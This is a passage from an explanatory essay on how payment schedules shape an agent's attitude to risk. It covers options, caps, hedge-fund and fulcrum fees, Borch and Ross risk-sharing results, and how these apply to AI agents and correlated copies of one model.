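Ross calls the first part the convexity effect, and it depends only on the shape of the pay schedule. It pushes the agent towards risk if the schedule is convex, meaning that each extra dollar of gain adds more to the agent's pay than the last, and away from risk if each extra dollar adds less.

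The middle term is the translation effect. An agent that receives $500 out of a $1,000,000 gain judges risks as someone with $500 would, who may be more or less cautious than someone with a million. The last term is the magnification effect. An agent that gets less than a dollar for each extra dollar of gain faces a smaller gamble than the owner would, which makes it less cautious, while an agent that gets more than a dollar faces a larger one.

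Suppose a schedule pays in proportion to the square of the gain, so f(x) = kx², and the agent has no outside wealth. Doubling the gain quadruples the pay, which sounds like a strong encouragement to gamble. For a CRRA agent the formula gives

Aᵥ(x) = 2γ/x − 1/x = (2γ − 1)/x

An owner with the same utility function would have a coefficient of γ/x. If γ is ½, the schedule lowers the coefficient to zero, and the agent values the $1,000,000 gamble at $500,000 instead of $250,000. If γ is 1, the coefficient stays at 1/x. If γ is 2, the coefficient rises from 2/x to 3/x, so the convex schedule makes the agent more cautious.

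Ross's main conclusion is that no schedule makes all expected-utility maximisers more risk-averse or all of them less so. This is because A(f(x)) and A(x) measure the agent's caution at two different levels of wealth, and they can vary independently. One agent could be almost risk-neutral around $500 and very cautious around $1,000,000, while another could be the reverse. The convexity term is the same for both agents, so a big enough gap between A(f(x)) and A(x) will outweigh it in either direction. The only exception is a schedule that gives the agent the whole gain, which changes nobody's attitude to risk. A principal therefore can't predict an agent's risk-taking from the contract alone.

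The same reasoning applies to a floor, although a floor is not smooth. Its convexity is all at the kink, the point where pay starts to rise. The kink has no effect on a gamble whose outcomes all lie above it, but it can have a very large effect on a gamble with outcomes on both sides of it.

### Options

A call option on the principal's assets is a common form of convex pay. If the assets end up above a fixed level, the strike price, the agent receives the excess. Otherwise it receives nothing. Ross said the folklore that options make agents more willing to take risks is false.

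Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, had already found cases that contradict it. She worked out the best investment policy for a risk-averse manager who is paid with a call option on the assets he controls and can adjust their risk over time. He invests so that the assets end up worth either far more or far less than the strike price. As their value falls towards zero, the volatility he chooses rises without limit. But at other times he may choose less volatility than he would if he were trading his own account, and giving him more options makes him reduce volatility.

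An agent with square-root utility and no outside wealth shows why the manager avoids middling outcomes. Suppose it receives a share of whatever the principal gains above $400,000, and its current project will gain $500,000 for certain. It would rather have a 62.5% chance of $800,000 and otherwise nothing, which has the same average. Whatever its share, it prefers a fair gamble between zero and twice the strike price to any sure gain in between. When the sure gain is above $800,000, its usual risk aversion makes it refuse fair gambles. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, prove the general result that an agent able to add risk for free does so wherever its pay makes its utility convex in output.

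The running example also shows the effect of adding options. If the CARA agent receives 0.05% of any gain above $200,000, the safe $300,000 project pays it $50. The gamble pays $400 or nothing, which the agent values at $67.50, so it gambles. With four times as many options, the agent receives 0.2% of any gain above the same strike price. The safe project then pays $200. The gamble pays $1,600 or nothing, which the agent values at only about $69, so it plays safe. The agent's choice changes only because the stakes are larger.

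### Caps

Principals sometimes cap an agent's pay to avoid paying out a very large sum after one lucky result. A cap makes the agent cautious about any gamble that might push its pay past the cap, because the agent loses the part of the gain above the cap but still bears the whole shortfall if the gamble fails.

Suppose a risk-neutral agent has a 0.05% share with a cap of $250. The gamble now pays the agent $250 or nothing, an average of $125, while the safe project still pays $150. The agent therefore chooses the safe project, even though the principal is also risk-neutral. Any cap below $300 has the same result. A $5,000 cap gives the principal less protection against overpaying, but the agent chooses between these projects as it would with no cap.

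The next table compares the schedules when the agent chooses between the safe $300,000 and the even chance of $1,000,000. A risk-neutral principal prefers the gamble in every row.

| Schedule | Pay from the safe project | Pay from the gamble | Risk-neutral agent | CARA agent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the whole gain | $150 | $500 or $0 | Gambles | Plays safe |
| 0.05% of the gain above $400,000 | $0 | $300 or $0 | Gambles | Gambles |
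| 0.05% of the gain above $200,000 | $50 | $400 or $0 | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.2% of the gain above $200,000 | $200 | $1,600 or $0 | Gambles | Plays safe |
| 0.05% of the whole gain, up to $250 | $150 | $250 or $0 | Plays safe | Plays safe |

Many contracts have both a floor and a cap, and so do training schemes that clip an AI system's rewards to a fixed range. An agent tends to gamble near the floor, where it has little to lose, and to protect what it has near the cap, where it has little to gain. The same agent may do both within a year as its results rise and fall.

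### Bounded utility

A utility function can act like a cap even when the contract has none. The running example's function, 1 − e^(−0.01w), never exceeds 1. A payment of $500 brings it to 0.993, so any further payment is nearly worthless to the agent.

With a 0.05% share, the CARA agent values an even chance of $1,000,000 at about $137,300. However large the prize, that value never exceeds about $138,600. To give up the safe $300,000, this agent needs a 78.2% chance of gaining $1,000,000, and it would still need a 77.7% chance if the prize were unlimited. A principal that wants an agent to pursue long shots with enormous payoffs, as a venture capital fund does, could not persuade this one to do so by offering it a share of the payoffs.

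CRRA functions also have an upper bound if γ is above one. An agent with γ = 2, $100 of outside wealth and a 0.05% share values an even chance of any gain for the principal, no matter how large, at no more than a certain gain of $200,000 for the principal. Log utility has no upper bound, but it rises much less than proportionally with very large gains.

A smaller share raises the limits for the CARA agent and the agent with γ = 2 but does not remove them. The principal therefore needs to know the largest gain the agent might have to weigh, and to choose a share small enough that the agent's payment for that gain falls where the curve is still rising.

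### Ruin

Some utility functions, including log utility and every CRRA function with γ above one, fall without limit as wealth approaches zero. An agent with such a utility function and no wealth besides its share would take any sure gain, however small, over a gamble that might pay it nothing. It would prefer a sure $1 gain for the principal to a 99.9999% chance of a $1,000,000 gain. Changing the share makes no difference, because the agent still gets nothing when the principal gains nothing.

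A little outside wealth removes this extreme caution. If a log agent with a 0.05% share has $1 of outside wealth, it values that 99.9999% chance at about $6 less than $1,000,000. It is still very cautious about the running example, where the chance of getting nothing is one half. It values that gamble at about $4,500 with one cent of outside wealth and $42,800 with $1. Few people who go without a bonus are left with no wealth at all, so for most of them the log function with zero outside wealth is the wrong description.

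If the agent shares losses, it can be ruined even if it has outside wealth, and the size of its share then matters. An agent with log utility, $100 and a 0.05% share loses everything if the principal loses $200,000, so it will refuse any project that could lose that much, however small the chance. Doubling the share to 0.1% halves the ruinous loss to $100,000.

A proportional share of losses also doesn't stop an agent from risking its principal's ruin. Suppose the principal has log utility and $1,000,000 in total, and a project has even odds of gaining $1,100,000 or losing $1,000,000. The principal would never accept the project, because it could lose everything. An agent with the same log utility, $10,000 of its own and a 0.05% share of gains and losses would accept, because it would either gain $550 or lose $500, which is only 5% of its wealth.

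### Hedge-fund fees

Hedge funds are the best-documented case of a share with a floor. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) gives the usual terms as an annual management fee of 1% to 2% of assets plus a performance fee, most often 20% of returns above a benchmark. If the fund loses money, the manager doesn't pay 20% of the loss. But most funds have a high-water mark, so after a loss the manager earns no performance fee until the fund regains its previous peak.

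*The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) estimates what this arrangement cost investors in nearly 6,000 funds between 1995 and 2016, calculating fees from the funds' reported returns. The contracts set an average performance fee of 19.0% of gross profits, but over the whole period investors paid $113.3 billion of their $228.2 billion in gross profits, or 49.6%, in performance fees. A symmetric fee at the same rate would have cost them $69.8 billion less.

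Half of the gap arose because each fund has its own floor. An investor whose first fund gains $10 million and whose second loses $10 million has made nothing, but owes the first manager $2 million. Ben-David and colleagues estimate that such losses raised the effective rate from 19.0% to 34.5%. In 2008 the funds together lost $147.1 billion before fees, and investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees. Ben-David and colleagues point out that separate floors give a hedge-fund firm a reason to run several funds instead of one.

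The same thing can happen to any principal who pays an agent project by project. Take two independent projects, each of which gains or loses $1,000,000 at even odds. A 1% share with a floor on each project pays the agent $10,000 on average, while the same share with a single floor on the total pays $5,000. Before paying the agent, the principal makes nothing on average either way.

Most of the remaining gap arose because high-water marks protect investors only while the fund stays open and they stay in it. Suppose a manager earns a $2 million performance fee on a $10 million gain and the fund then loses the $10 million. The investors are entitled to pay no performance fee on the next $10 million of gains, but they lose that entitlement if they withdraw their money or the fund closes. Investors tended to withdraw after losses, and managers were much more likely to close their funds after large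 losses than after large gains. Withdrawals added 8.4 percentage points to the effective rate, and closures added 5.4.

These figures measure how lopsided the fees were in practice, but not how much extra risk the managers took because of it. *Incentives and risk taking in hedge funds* (Kouwenberg and Ziemba, 2007) found that funds with higher performance fees had more downside risk. But the funds chose their own fees, and managers who like risk may also prefer contracts with high performance fees.

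A manager also gains from good returns beyond the stated fee, because investors move money into funds that have done well, and a larger fund earns larger fees. *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, 2013) conservatively estimates that these later inflows give the average manager an incentive four times as large as the direct one, so a calculation based on the 20% alone would leave out most of what the manager stands to gain from a good year.

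### Gaming a performance fee

A fee without penalties for losses also attracts managers who have no skill. Suppose one of them holds $100 million in safe assets and sells a fair bet against a rare event. Each year there is a 90% chance that the fund earns an extra $11.1 million and a 10% chance that it loses everything, so the bet adds nothing on average. With a 20% performance fee, the manager receives about $2.2 million in the first year if the event doesn't happen. The manager also has a 59% chance of going five years without a loss and looking like a very good investor over that period.

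Foster and Young prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that it is always possible for an unskilled trader to imitate a skilled trader's returns for a long period without knowing how the skilled trader earns them. They also show how to calculate the chance of success. If the fee has no penalty for underperformance, the imitator can earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled manager.

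After the financial crisis, reformers proposed delaying bonuses and letting investors claw them back after later losses. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concluded that these measures would not stop managers from gaming their fees unless managers also disclosed their positions and strategies. No payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone.

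This is a strong result, but it concerns who gets hired. A clawback may still discourage an agent from taking a bad bet, since it makes the agent bear some of the loss. But the principal can't use a clawback to determine whether several good years came from skill or from a bet that has not yet gone wrong. To find out, the principal has to look at what the agent did with the money.

### The manager's own money

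One way to make a manager share losses is to have them invest in the fund. In Kouwenberg and Ziemba's model, loss-averse managers take more risk as the performance fee rises, but they take much less risk when a substantial amount of their own money (at least 30%) is in the fund.

The example is a risk-neutral manager who owns part of the fund and takes 20% of the other investors' gains. With a 30% stake, the manager receives 44% of any gain (30% as an owner plus 20% of the remaining 70%) and bears 30% of any loss. The last column gives the manager's average return from the project with a 40% chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 60% chance of losing the same amount.

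| Manager's stake | Share of gains | Share of losses | Average return to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | $80,000 |
| 10% | 28% | 10% | $52,000 |
| 30% | 44% | 30% | −$4,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | −$60,000 |

The manager turns the project down if their stake is above about 28.6%. This is close to Kouwenberg and Ziemba's figure only by coincidence, because it would take a larger stake to deter the manager from a less unfavourable project. A stake narrows the gap between the manager's shares of gains and losses, but closes it only when the manager owns the whole fund. A very large stake can also make a risk-averse manager too cautious, since much of their wealth depends on one fund.

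Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, in *Role of managerial incentives and discretion in hedge fund performance*, found that funds performed better if their managers owned more of the fund or if they had high-water marks. The performance fee percentage did not by itself explain performance. If that pattern is causal, having managers share losses matters more than giving them a high percentage of the gains.

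### Symmetric fees

Since Congress amended the Investment Advisers Act in 1970, an American mutual fund that pays its adviser a performance fee has had to reduce the fee for results below an index as much as it raises the fee for results above it. This is usually called a fulcrum fee. The reduction comes out of a base fee, so the adviser does not need to pay the investors after a bad year. Other principals can do the same. An agent with no money can bear 1% of losses up to $1,000,000 if the principal first sets aside a fixed fee of $10,000 and deducts the agent's share of any loss from it.

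Elton, Gruber and Blake's *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (2003) examined funds that use performance fees. CFA Institute's digest of the study, published under the same title in 2003, reports a sample of 108 funds in 1999. Only 1.7% of stock and bond funds used such fees, but those funds held 10.5% of the assets. Their managers were better at choosing stocks but earned no extra fee on average, because the funds moved less than their benchmarks and so lagged them when the market rose.

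The symmetry did not remove the effect on risk. Elton and colleagues found that funds with these fees took more risk than funds without them, and increased it after a period of poor performance. According to the CFA Institute digest, they were also more likely to reduce it after a good one. One possible reason is that fulcrum fees commonly have an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a fee can rise or fall by at most $200,000, and reaches those limits when the fund is $10 million ahead of or behind the index. A manager who is $10 million behind loses no more of the fee by falling further, and a risky bet might help the fund catch up. A manager who is $10 million ahead can't earn a higher fee by taking risks, but could lose some of it. This fits the pattern in the study, although the fund's need to attract new investors could produce it too.

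A fulcrum fee also depends on gains relative to an index, so the adviser shares only part of the investors' risk. If the index and the fund both fall by 40%, the investors lose 40% but the adviser's fee rate stays the same. A risk-averse adviser with such a fee will tend to stay close to the index, even if the index doesn't suit the investors.

Servaes and Sigurdsson also studied mutual funds, but found that those with performance fees were no more volatile than others. The funds with performance fees did charge substantially more in total, and Servaes and Sigurdsson advise investors to look closely at the benchmark that decides when the fee is due. If the benchmark is easy to beat, the performance fee is close to a fixed fee and would give the manager little reason to change the fund's risk.

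### An experiment with other people's money

In all of these comparisons, funds, managers and investors choose each other, which weakens the evidence. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the incentives themselves. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm, Tyran and colleagues (2020) had a large and varied sample of people take risks on behalf of others. Some decision-makers had bonus contracts or pay based on relative performance, both of which rewarded taking more risk.

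People responded to these incentives without much apparent concern for those whose money was at stake, though the response varied from person to person and certain personality traits weakened it. Loss aversion and career worries may restrain professionals more than they restrain participants in an experiment, where the sums are smaller. But the participants were not a self-selected group of traders, and the researchers concluded that indifference to other people's risk can flourish without "financial psychopaths". A principal who leaves losses out of the contract and relies on the agent's goodwill instead would get very different results from different agents.

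## Setting the share or reshaping the payment

A principal has to decide how cautious the agent should be with the principal's money before it can design a payment. A small enough share makes most agents nearly risk-neutral, but not every principal wants that. For example, a company may want a single agent to be nearly risk-neutral but a thousand copies of it to be much more cautious.

### Diversification and correlated copies

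The same CARA principal, with a coefficient of 0.000001, values an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing at about $379,900, which is $120,100 less than the average payoff. If it can instead divide the money among 100 independent projects, each of which yields $10,000 or nothing at even odds, it values each project at $4,987.50 and all of them together at $498,750. The average total is still $500,000, but the risk premium has fallen to $1,250. This principal would want its agents to be almost risk-neutral about each small project.

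If each project has variance σ², n independent projects have total variance nσ². Their standard deviation grows only with the square root of n, while their average payoff grows with n. If the projects are perfectly correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail, the variance is n²σ² and the standard deviation grows as fast as the average. For the 100 small projects, the standard deviation is $50,000 if they are independent and $500,000 if they are perfectly correlated. The correlated projects are equivalent to the original million-dollar gamble, so the principal values them at $379,900, or $3,799 each.

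Copies of one AI model can easily make correlated bets, because they have the same training and may misjudge a market in the same way. Suppose each of 100 copies chooses between a safe $4,500 and the $10,000 gamble. The principal wants the copies to gamble if their results are independent and to take the safe $4,500 if they all win or lose together. A copy that looks only at its own project can't tell which case it is in.

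Most cases will fall between these two. If every pair of projects has a correlation of ρ, the total variance is nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For small projects, the principal should therefore want each copy to act as if its coefficient were about

a_P × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where a_P is the principal's own coefficient. With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.1, this is 10.9 times a_P. With 10,000 copies and the same correlation, it is about 1,000 times a_P, so even a weak correlation matters a great deal when there are many copies.

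In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that designers and regulators, who can control many artificial agents at once, should want each of them to be risk-neutral. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Over 100 such choices, always taking the chance saves 150 people on average instead of 100. Thoma puts the probability of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%.

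She assumes that the 100 rescues are independent. If a single fault in the software decided them all, taking the chance would be equally likely to save 300 people or nobody. It would then be 50% likely to do worse than the cautious policy. A designer might still accept that gamble, but could no longer defend it by saying that it almost certainly saves more lives.

Having many projects doesn't by itself make a principal less averse to the risk of each one. A CARA principal values independent gambles separately and adds up the results, so it values the hundredth million-dollar gamble at $379,900, just like the first. Thoma acknowledges a related puzzle from the economist Paul Samuelson, which is that expected utility theory is hard to reconcile with caution about one gamble and boldness about a hundred. In the example above, the principal is nearly risk-neutral because each project is small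 compared with its risk tolerance (the reciprocal of its absolute risk aversion), which is $1,000,000.

### Copying the user's attitude

An individual user has fewer projects than a company and may want a more cautious agent. Thoma thinks that many human rescue coordinators would save the one person for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. An agent standing in for such a coordinator should be able to make the same choice. The right attitude to risk therefore depends on whether the agent acts for its user or for whoever controls all the agents, and a designer can't always satisfy both.

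*Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes agents that represent their users from agents that serve as tools. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in its user's name is a representative, and it should copy the user's attitude to risk because other people will treat its choices as the user's own. A developer can give a tool whatever attitude to risk tends to produce good results, as long as users can see the tool's track record and choose among alternatives.

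Whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk depends largely on why the user dislikes risk. Suppose a financial adviser puts a cautious client's retirement savings into an extremely risky bet, which pays off and leaves the client slightly richer than safe investments would have. The adviser has not harmed a client who cares only about the money, but has harmed one who also minds having their savings at risk. An agent acting for the second kind of client should copy the client's attitude even when another attitude would earn more.

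A user's attitudes may also conflict with each other. Someone who would refuse each risky investment on its own may also want to avoid being poor in retirement. Rethink Priorities reproduces a brokerage firm's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, in which $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The conservative portfolio's worst loss was 14%, and the aggressive one's was 44%. An agent that copied this person's dislike of short-term losses could leave them with less than half the money they would have had in the aggressive portfolio.

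The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that an agent that doesn't know the user's attitude to risk should assume the most risk-avoidant one within reason. She gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing the belts, but not to fix them and arrive late. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* objects that this principle counts the harm of a bad outcome but not the harm of missing a good one. A client with an overcautious adviser loses future income, which is the same kind of harm as losing savings.

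The objection is persuasive for ordinary investments, where both errors cost money, but less so for seat belts, because arriving on time can't make up for a serious injury. A principal that has to guess should therefore lean towards caution when the bad outcome would be hard to repair. Even a user who wants to take great risks may not be entitled to an agent that takes them. Rethink Priorities asks whether a developer could responsibly offer a financial assistant that might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets. One of its suggested designs copies the user's attitude to risk only within limits.

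### The matching share

If the principal and the agent both have CARA utility functions, a proportional share can give the agent exactly the principal's attitude. Let a_A be the agent's coefficient. Towards the principal's dollars it becomes s × a_A, while the principal's own coefficient on the after-payment reading is (1 − s) × a_P. Setting the two equal gives

s = a_P / (a_A + a_P)

With a_A = 0.01 and a_P = 0.000001, the share is about 0.01%, so the agent receives about $100 if the project yields $1,000,000. The agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $37.99, which is its share of a sure gain of about $379,900. The principal also values an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing at about $379,900.

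On the whole-gain reading, which ignores the cost of paying the agent, the formula is s = a_P/a_A. Here it gives 0.01%, so the choice of reading hardly matters. It matters a lot when the two parties are about equally cautious. If their coefficients are the same, the after-payment reading gives the agent a share of one half, while the whole-gain reading gives 100%. If the principal is more cautious than the agent, the whole-gain reading gives an absurd share of more than 100%.

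A CARA agent's outside wealth doesn't affect its choices, so the principal can add any fixed fee without disturbing the match. The fee can raise the agent's pay to a level it will accept. A share above the matching one makes this agent too cautious, and a share below it makes the agent too bold. A principal who isn't sure of the coefficients and agrees with Buchak would err towards the larger share.

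For a risk-neutral principal, a_P is zero, so the matching share is also zero. But an agent with no share is indifferent between all projects, so the principal has to approximate the matching share with a small positive one. If the principal will tolerate a risk premium of 1% of the average payoff ($5,000 in the running example), the small-share formula for the premium, ½ × s × a_A × Var(x), gives a share of 0.0004%, and the agent receives at most $4.

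### Efficient risk-sharing

The matching share also divides the risk efficiently, in the sense of Pareto optimality. Karl Borch worked out the condition for this in 1962, when he was studying how insurance companies share risks with one another. To find an efficient schedule, maximise a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, with a weight of λ on the agent's. For each possible gain, the best payment satisfies

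U′(x − f(x)) = λ × u′(f(x))

The ratio of the value the principal puts on an extra dollar to the value the agent puts on it is therefore the same in every outcome. If the ratio were higher in one outcome than in another, both could gain by having the agent give up some pay in the first outcome in return for more in the second.

For two CARA parties, the condition becomes

a_P × e^(−a_P(x − f)) = λ × a_A × e^(−a_A f)

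Taking logarithms and solving for f gives

f(x) = [a_P / (a_A + a_P)] × x + a constant

This is the matching share plus a fixed fee. Martin and Réveillac (2019), in *Analysis of the Risk-Sharing Principal-Agent problem through the Reverse-Hölder inequality*, prove that no other payment satisfies Borch's condition for two CARA parties. They also show that this contract, with a fee just large enough for the agent to accept the job, is the unique best one for a principal who can observe and dictate the agent's effort.

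The formula is simpler in terms of risk tolerance. The principal's tolerance is $1,000,000 and the agent's is $100, so the agent bears 100/1,000,100 of the risk. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson extended the analysis to syndicates, groups that make a risky decision together and divide the result. If all the members have CARA utility functions, each member's efficient share is its risk tolerance divided by the group's total.

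This suggests a way to pay many copies of an AI system without estimating the correlation between their bets. A principal and 100 copies, each copy with a tolerance of $100, form a syndicate with a total tolerance of $1,010,000. The principal can pay each copy 100/1,010,000, or about 0.0099%, of the combined gain from all the projects. Each copy then ranks the possible combined results exactly as the principal does, whether or not the projects are independent. But a copy needs to know what the others are doing to act on that ranking, and its pay depends very little on its own project.

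If the principal pays each copy only for its own project and expects all the projects to succeed or fail together, it should use a target coefficient of 100 × a_P, which raises the share to about 1%. The larger share makes the copies more cautious, which they need to be because their mistakes coincide.

Both calculations assume that each copy cares only about its own pay. Forethought considers copies that value a payment to another copy as much as a payment to themselves, and so care about the total paid to all of them. Paying each copy 0.01% of its own gain would then match the principal's attitude to risk, because the total would be 0.01% of the combined gain. Paying each copy 0.0099% of the combined gain would bring the total to about 1% of that gain and make the copies about 100 times too cautious.

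### The principle of similarity

An efficient schedule doesn't always make the agent choose what the principal wants. Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, published in 1973, studied schedules that do. He called the requirement the similarity condition:

U(x − f(x)) = a × u(f(x)) + b

for some constants a and b, with a positive. The left side is the principal's utility after paying the agent. The constants don't affect the ranking, so both parties rank every gamble alike.

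Ross showed that any two of three properties imply the remaining one: similarity, efficient risk-sharing and a linear schedule (a constant share plus a fixed amount). He gave the full treatment in a companion paper on the principle of similarity. All three properties hold together over a range of weights λ only if both parties' risk tolerances are linear in wealth and have the same slope:

principal's tolerance = cw + d, agent's tolerance = cw + e

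The constants d and e can differ, but the slope c has to be the same for both parties. A CARA party's tolerance is 1/α at every level of wealth, so its slope is zero, and any two CARA parties qualify. A CRRA party's tolerance is w/γ, which has a slope of 1/γ, so two CRRA parties qualify only if they have the same γ. The utility functions log w, log(w + 100) and log(w − 100) all give a tolerance with a slope of one, so a principal with any of these can match an agent with any other.

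When the slopes agree but aren't zero, the fixed fee affects the match. Suppose both parties have log utility, the principal has $1,000,000 in other wealth, and the agent has $100. On the whole-gain reading, they match when the agent's outside wealth divided by its share equals the principal's other wealth, so the share must be 0.01%. If the principal would rather pay a 0.05% share, it can add a fixed fee of $400, which brings the agent's $100 to $500, and $500 divided by 0.0005 is also $1,000,000. Under either contract, the agent and the principal both value the running example's gamble at $414,200.

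No linear schedule can match two CRRA parties with different coefficients, γ_A and γ_P. Suppose the agent has outside wealth w₀, including any fixed fee, and a share of s. Its tolerance towards the principal's dollars is

x/γ_A + w₀/(s × γ_A)

On the whole-gain reading, the principal's tolerance is x/γ_P + W/γ_P. Plotted against the gain x, the agent's and principal's tolerances are straight lines with different slopes, so they meet at most once. Changing the share or the fee moves the agent's line up or down but doesn't change its slope. The after-payment reading gives the same result, because the slope of the principal's line is still 1/γ_P.

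A compromise share can still work over a narrow range. Suppose the principal has log utility and $1,000,000, while the agent has γ = 2 and $100. With a share of about 0.0041%, both value the $1,000,000 gamble at $414,200. But if the project yields $10 million or nothing, the principal values it at about $2.32 million and the agent at $1.63 million. If a safe alternative paid $2 million, the agent would turn down the project even though the principal wanted it.

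The principal could also change the share over time. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (Bolton and Harris, 2013) studies two CRRA investors with different coefficients who share a risky venture. If the investors don't look ahead, each one's efficient share at any moment is the other's absolute risk aversion divided by the sum of both, as in the CARA formula. But under CRRA, absolute risk aversion depends on wealth, so the shares have to change as the venture makes or loses money. For the agent with γ = 2, the agent's share is about 0.005% when it has $100 and 0.01% when it has $200.

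Investors who look ahead also consider how today's split will affect their ability to insure each other later. The less cautious investor should sometimes take more risk than the simple formula implies, and sometimes less. Bolton and Harris could derive only approximate formulas for this case. Most principals would find it simpler to recalculate the share from time to time.

### The inverse payment schedule

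If no share fits, the principal can bend the payment schedule so that it offsets the bend in the agent's utility function. Let U be the target, the utility function that the principal wants the agent to apply to its gains. The schedule is

f(x) = u⁻¹(a + bU(x))

where b is positive and u⁻¹ converts an amount of utility back into dollars. The agent's utility from a gain of x is then u(f(x)) = a + bU(x), so it ranks gambles exactly as U does. If the agent has outside wealth, the principal subtracts it from the payment.

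The squared schedule that made a square-root agent risk-neutral is one example, and the matching share is another. If both utility functions are CARA, setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives f(x) = (a_P/a_A) × x, which is the matching share on the whole-gain reading.

To make the agent in the running example risk-neutral, set U(x) = x and a = 0, and write k for b. The inverse of u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) is −100 × ln(1 − u), so

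f(x) = −100 × ln(1 − kx)

If the principal wants to pay $500 for a gain of $1,000,000, k has to be about 0.000000993. The payments rise slowly at first and then very fast.

| Gain to the principal | Payment with a 0.05% share | Payment with the inverse schedule |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50 | $10 |
| $300,000 | $150 | $35 |
| $500,000 | $250 | $69 |
| $900,000 | $450 | $224 |
| $1,000,000 | $500 | $500 |

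The last $100,000 of gain earns the agent more than the first $900,000. The safe $300,000 project now pays only $35, so the agent prefers the gamble. It values the gamble at exactly $500,000, as a risk-neutral principal would.

This schedule works only for a limited range of gains. The logarithm is defined only when kx is below one, so the formula is undefined for gains above about $1,006,800, and the payment grows without limit as gains approach that figure. The agent's utility can never exceed 1, so the principal can't keep adding the same amount of utility for every extra dollar of gain. If the principal expects gains of up to $10 million and still wants to pay at most $500, it has to choose a smaller k, and a $1,000,000 gain then earns the agent only about $10.

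An agent with log utility has no such ceiling, but the payments soon become impractically large. If the agent has $100 of its own and earns $500 from a $1,000,000 gain, the risk-neutral schedule is 100 × (6^(x/1,000,000) − 1). This pays $3,500 for a $2 million gain, $777,500 for a $5 million gain and about $28 million for a $7 million gain. A principal with log or CARA agents should therefore work out the largest possible gain before setting the schedule.

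Losses are easier to handle. Under the CARA schedule, the agent pays about $69 for a $1,000,000 loss. If the agent has no money, the principal can deduct this amount from a fixed fee, as with a fulcrum fee.

The inverse schedule also divides risk badly when the principal is risk-neutral. With the gamble, the principal pays the agent $250 on average, but the agent values this at only $69. A 0.05% share has the same cost, and a much smaller share would avoid most of it.

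### Errors in the agent's coefficient

The principal has to estimate the agent's utility function, and the inverse schedule can go badly wrong if the estimate is off. Forethought warns that developers lack fine control over the preferences of AI systems and shouldn't expect to hit a precise target. Suppose the principal designs the schedule for a coefficient of 0.01 but the agent's true coefficient is α. The agent's utility from a gain of x is then

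v(x) = 1 − (1 − kx)^(α/0.01)

If α is 0.01, the exponent is one and v is a straight line. If α is 0.02, the exponent is two, and v flattens as x rises, so the agent is still risk-averse. If α is 0.005, the exponent is one half, and v gets steeper as x rises. The agent is then risk-seeking, meaning it will accept a lower average gain in return for more risk.

The next table gives the sure gain that the agent values as much as an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing. A risk-neutral principal wants every entry to be $500,000. The dollar figures in the headings are the payments for a $1,000,000 gain, and each inverse schedule assumes a coefficient of 0.01.

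| True coefficient | Inverse schedule, $500 | 0.05% share, $500 | Inverse schedule, $5 | 0.0005% share, $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | $924,100 | $500,000 | $506,200 | $500,000 |
| 0.005 | $712,100 | $245,700 | $503,100 | $496,900 |
| 0.01 | $500,000 | $137,300 | $500,000 | $493,800 |
| 0.02 | $294,900 | $69,300 | $493,800 | $487,500 |

With the $500 inverse schedule, an agent with a coefficient of 0.005 would give up a sure $700,000 for the gamble. It would even trade a sure $500,000 for a 32% chance of $1,000,000, which costs the principal about $180,000 on average. An agent with a coefficient of 0.02 would narrowly prefer the safe $300,000.

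A purely proportional share can't make a risk-averse agent risk-seeking. The agent's coefficient of absolute risk aversion towards the principal's dollars is s × A(w₀ + sx), which is never negative if A isn't. If the share is set from a wrong estimate, the agent may be more or less cautious than the principal intended, but it will never prefer to add risk that doesn't raise the expected gain. This holds only if the share covers losses as well as gains, since a floor or a hurdle makes the payment schedule convex.

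An error about the shape of the utility function can do as much damage as an error about the coefficient. An agent with log utility and $100 has an absolute risk aversion of 0.01, the same as the CARA agent, so tests with gambles of a dollar or two would hardly distinguish them. But the log agent becomes less cautious as it gets richer, and with the $500 inverse schedule it values the gamble at about $770,500.

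The principal can protect itself by designing the schedule for the lowest coefficient it thinks plausible. If it assumes 0.005 and still pays $500 for a $1,000,000 gain, an agent with a coefficient of 0.01 values the gamble at about $316,500, so the agent is still risk-averse but prefers the gamble to the safe $300,000. An agent with a coefficient of 0.02 values the gamble at only $173,300 and takes the safe option, so the principal loses some good projects in exchange for the protection.

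When the payments are small, errors hardly matter, but the inverse schedule also gains little. The $5 version improves on a plain 0.0005% share by about $6,200 if the principal's estimate is right. Reshaping the payment makes a large difference only when the principal has some other reason to pay the agent a lot.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The principal is nearly risk-neutral and can keep the agent's pay small | A very small share of gains and losses | Fails for agents whose caution doesn't shrink with their pay |
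| Both parties are CARA | The matching share, a_P/(a_A + a_P), plus any fixed fee | Requires estimates of both coefficients |
| Both parties are CRRA with the same γ | A share and a fixed fee chosen together | The match changes as either party's wealth changes |
| Both parties are CRRA with different values of γ | A compromise share, recalculated from time to time | Matches only over a narrow range of gains |
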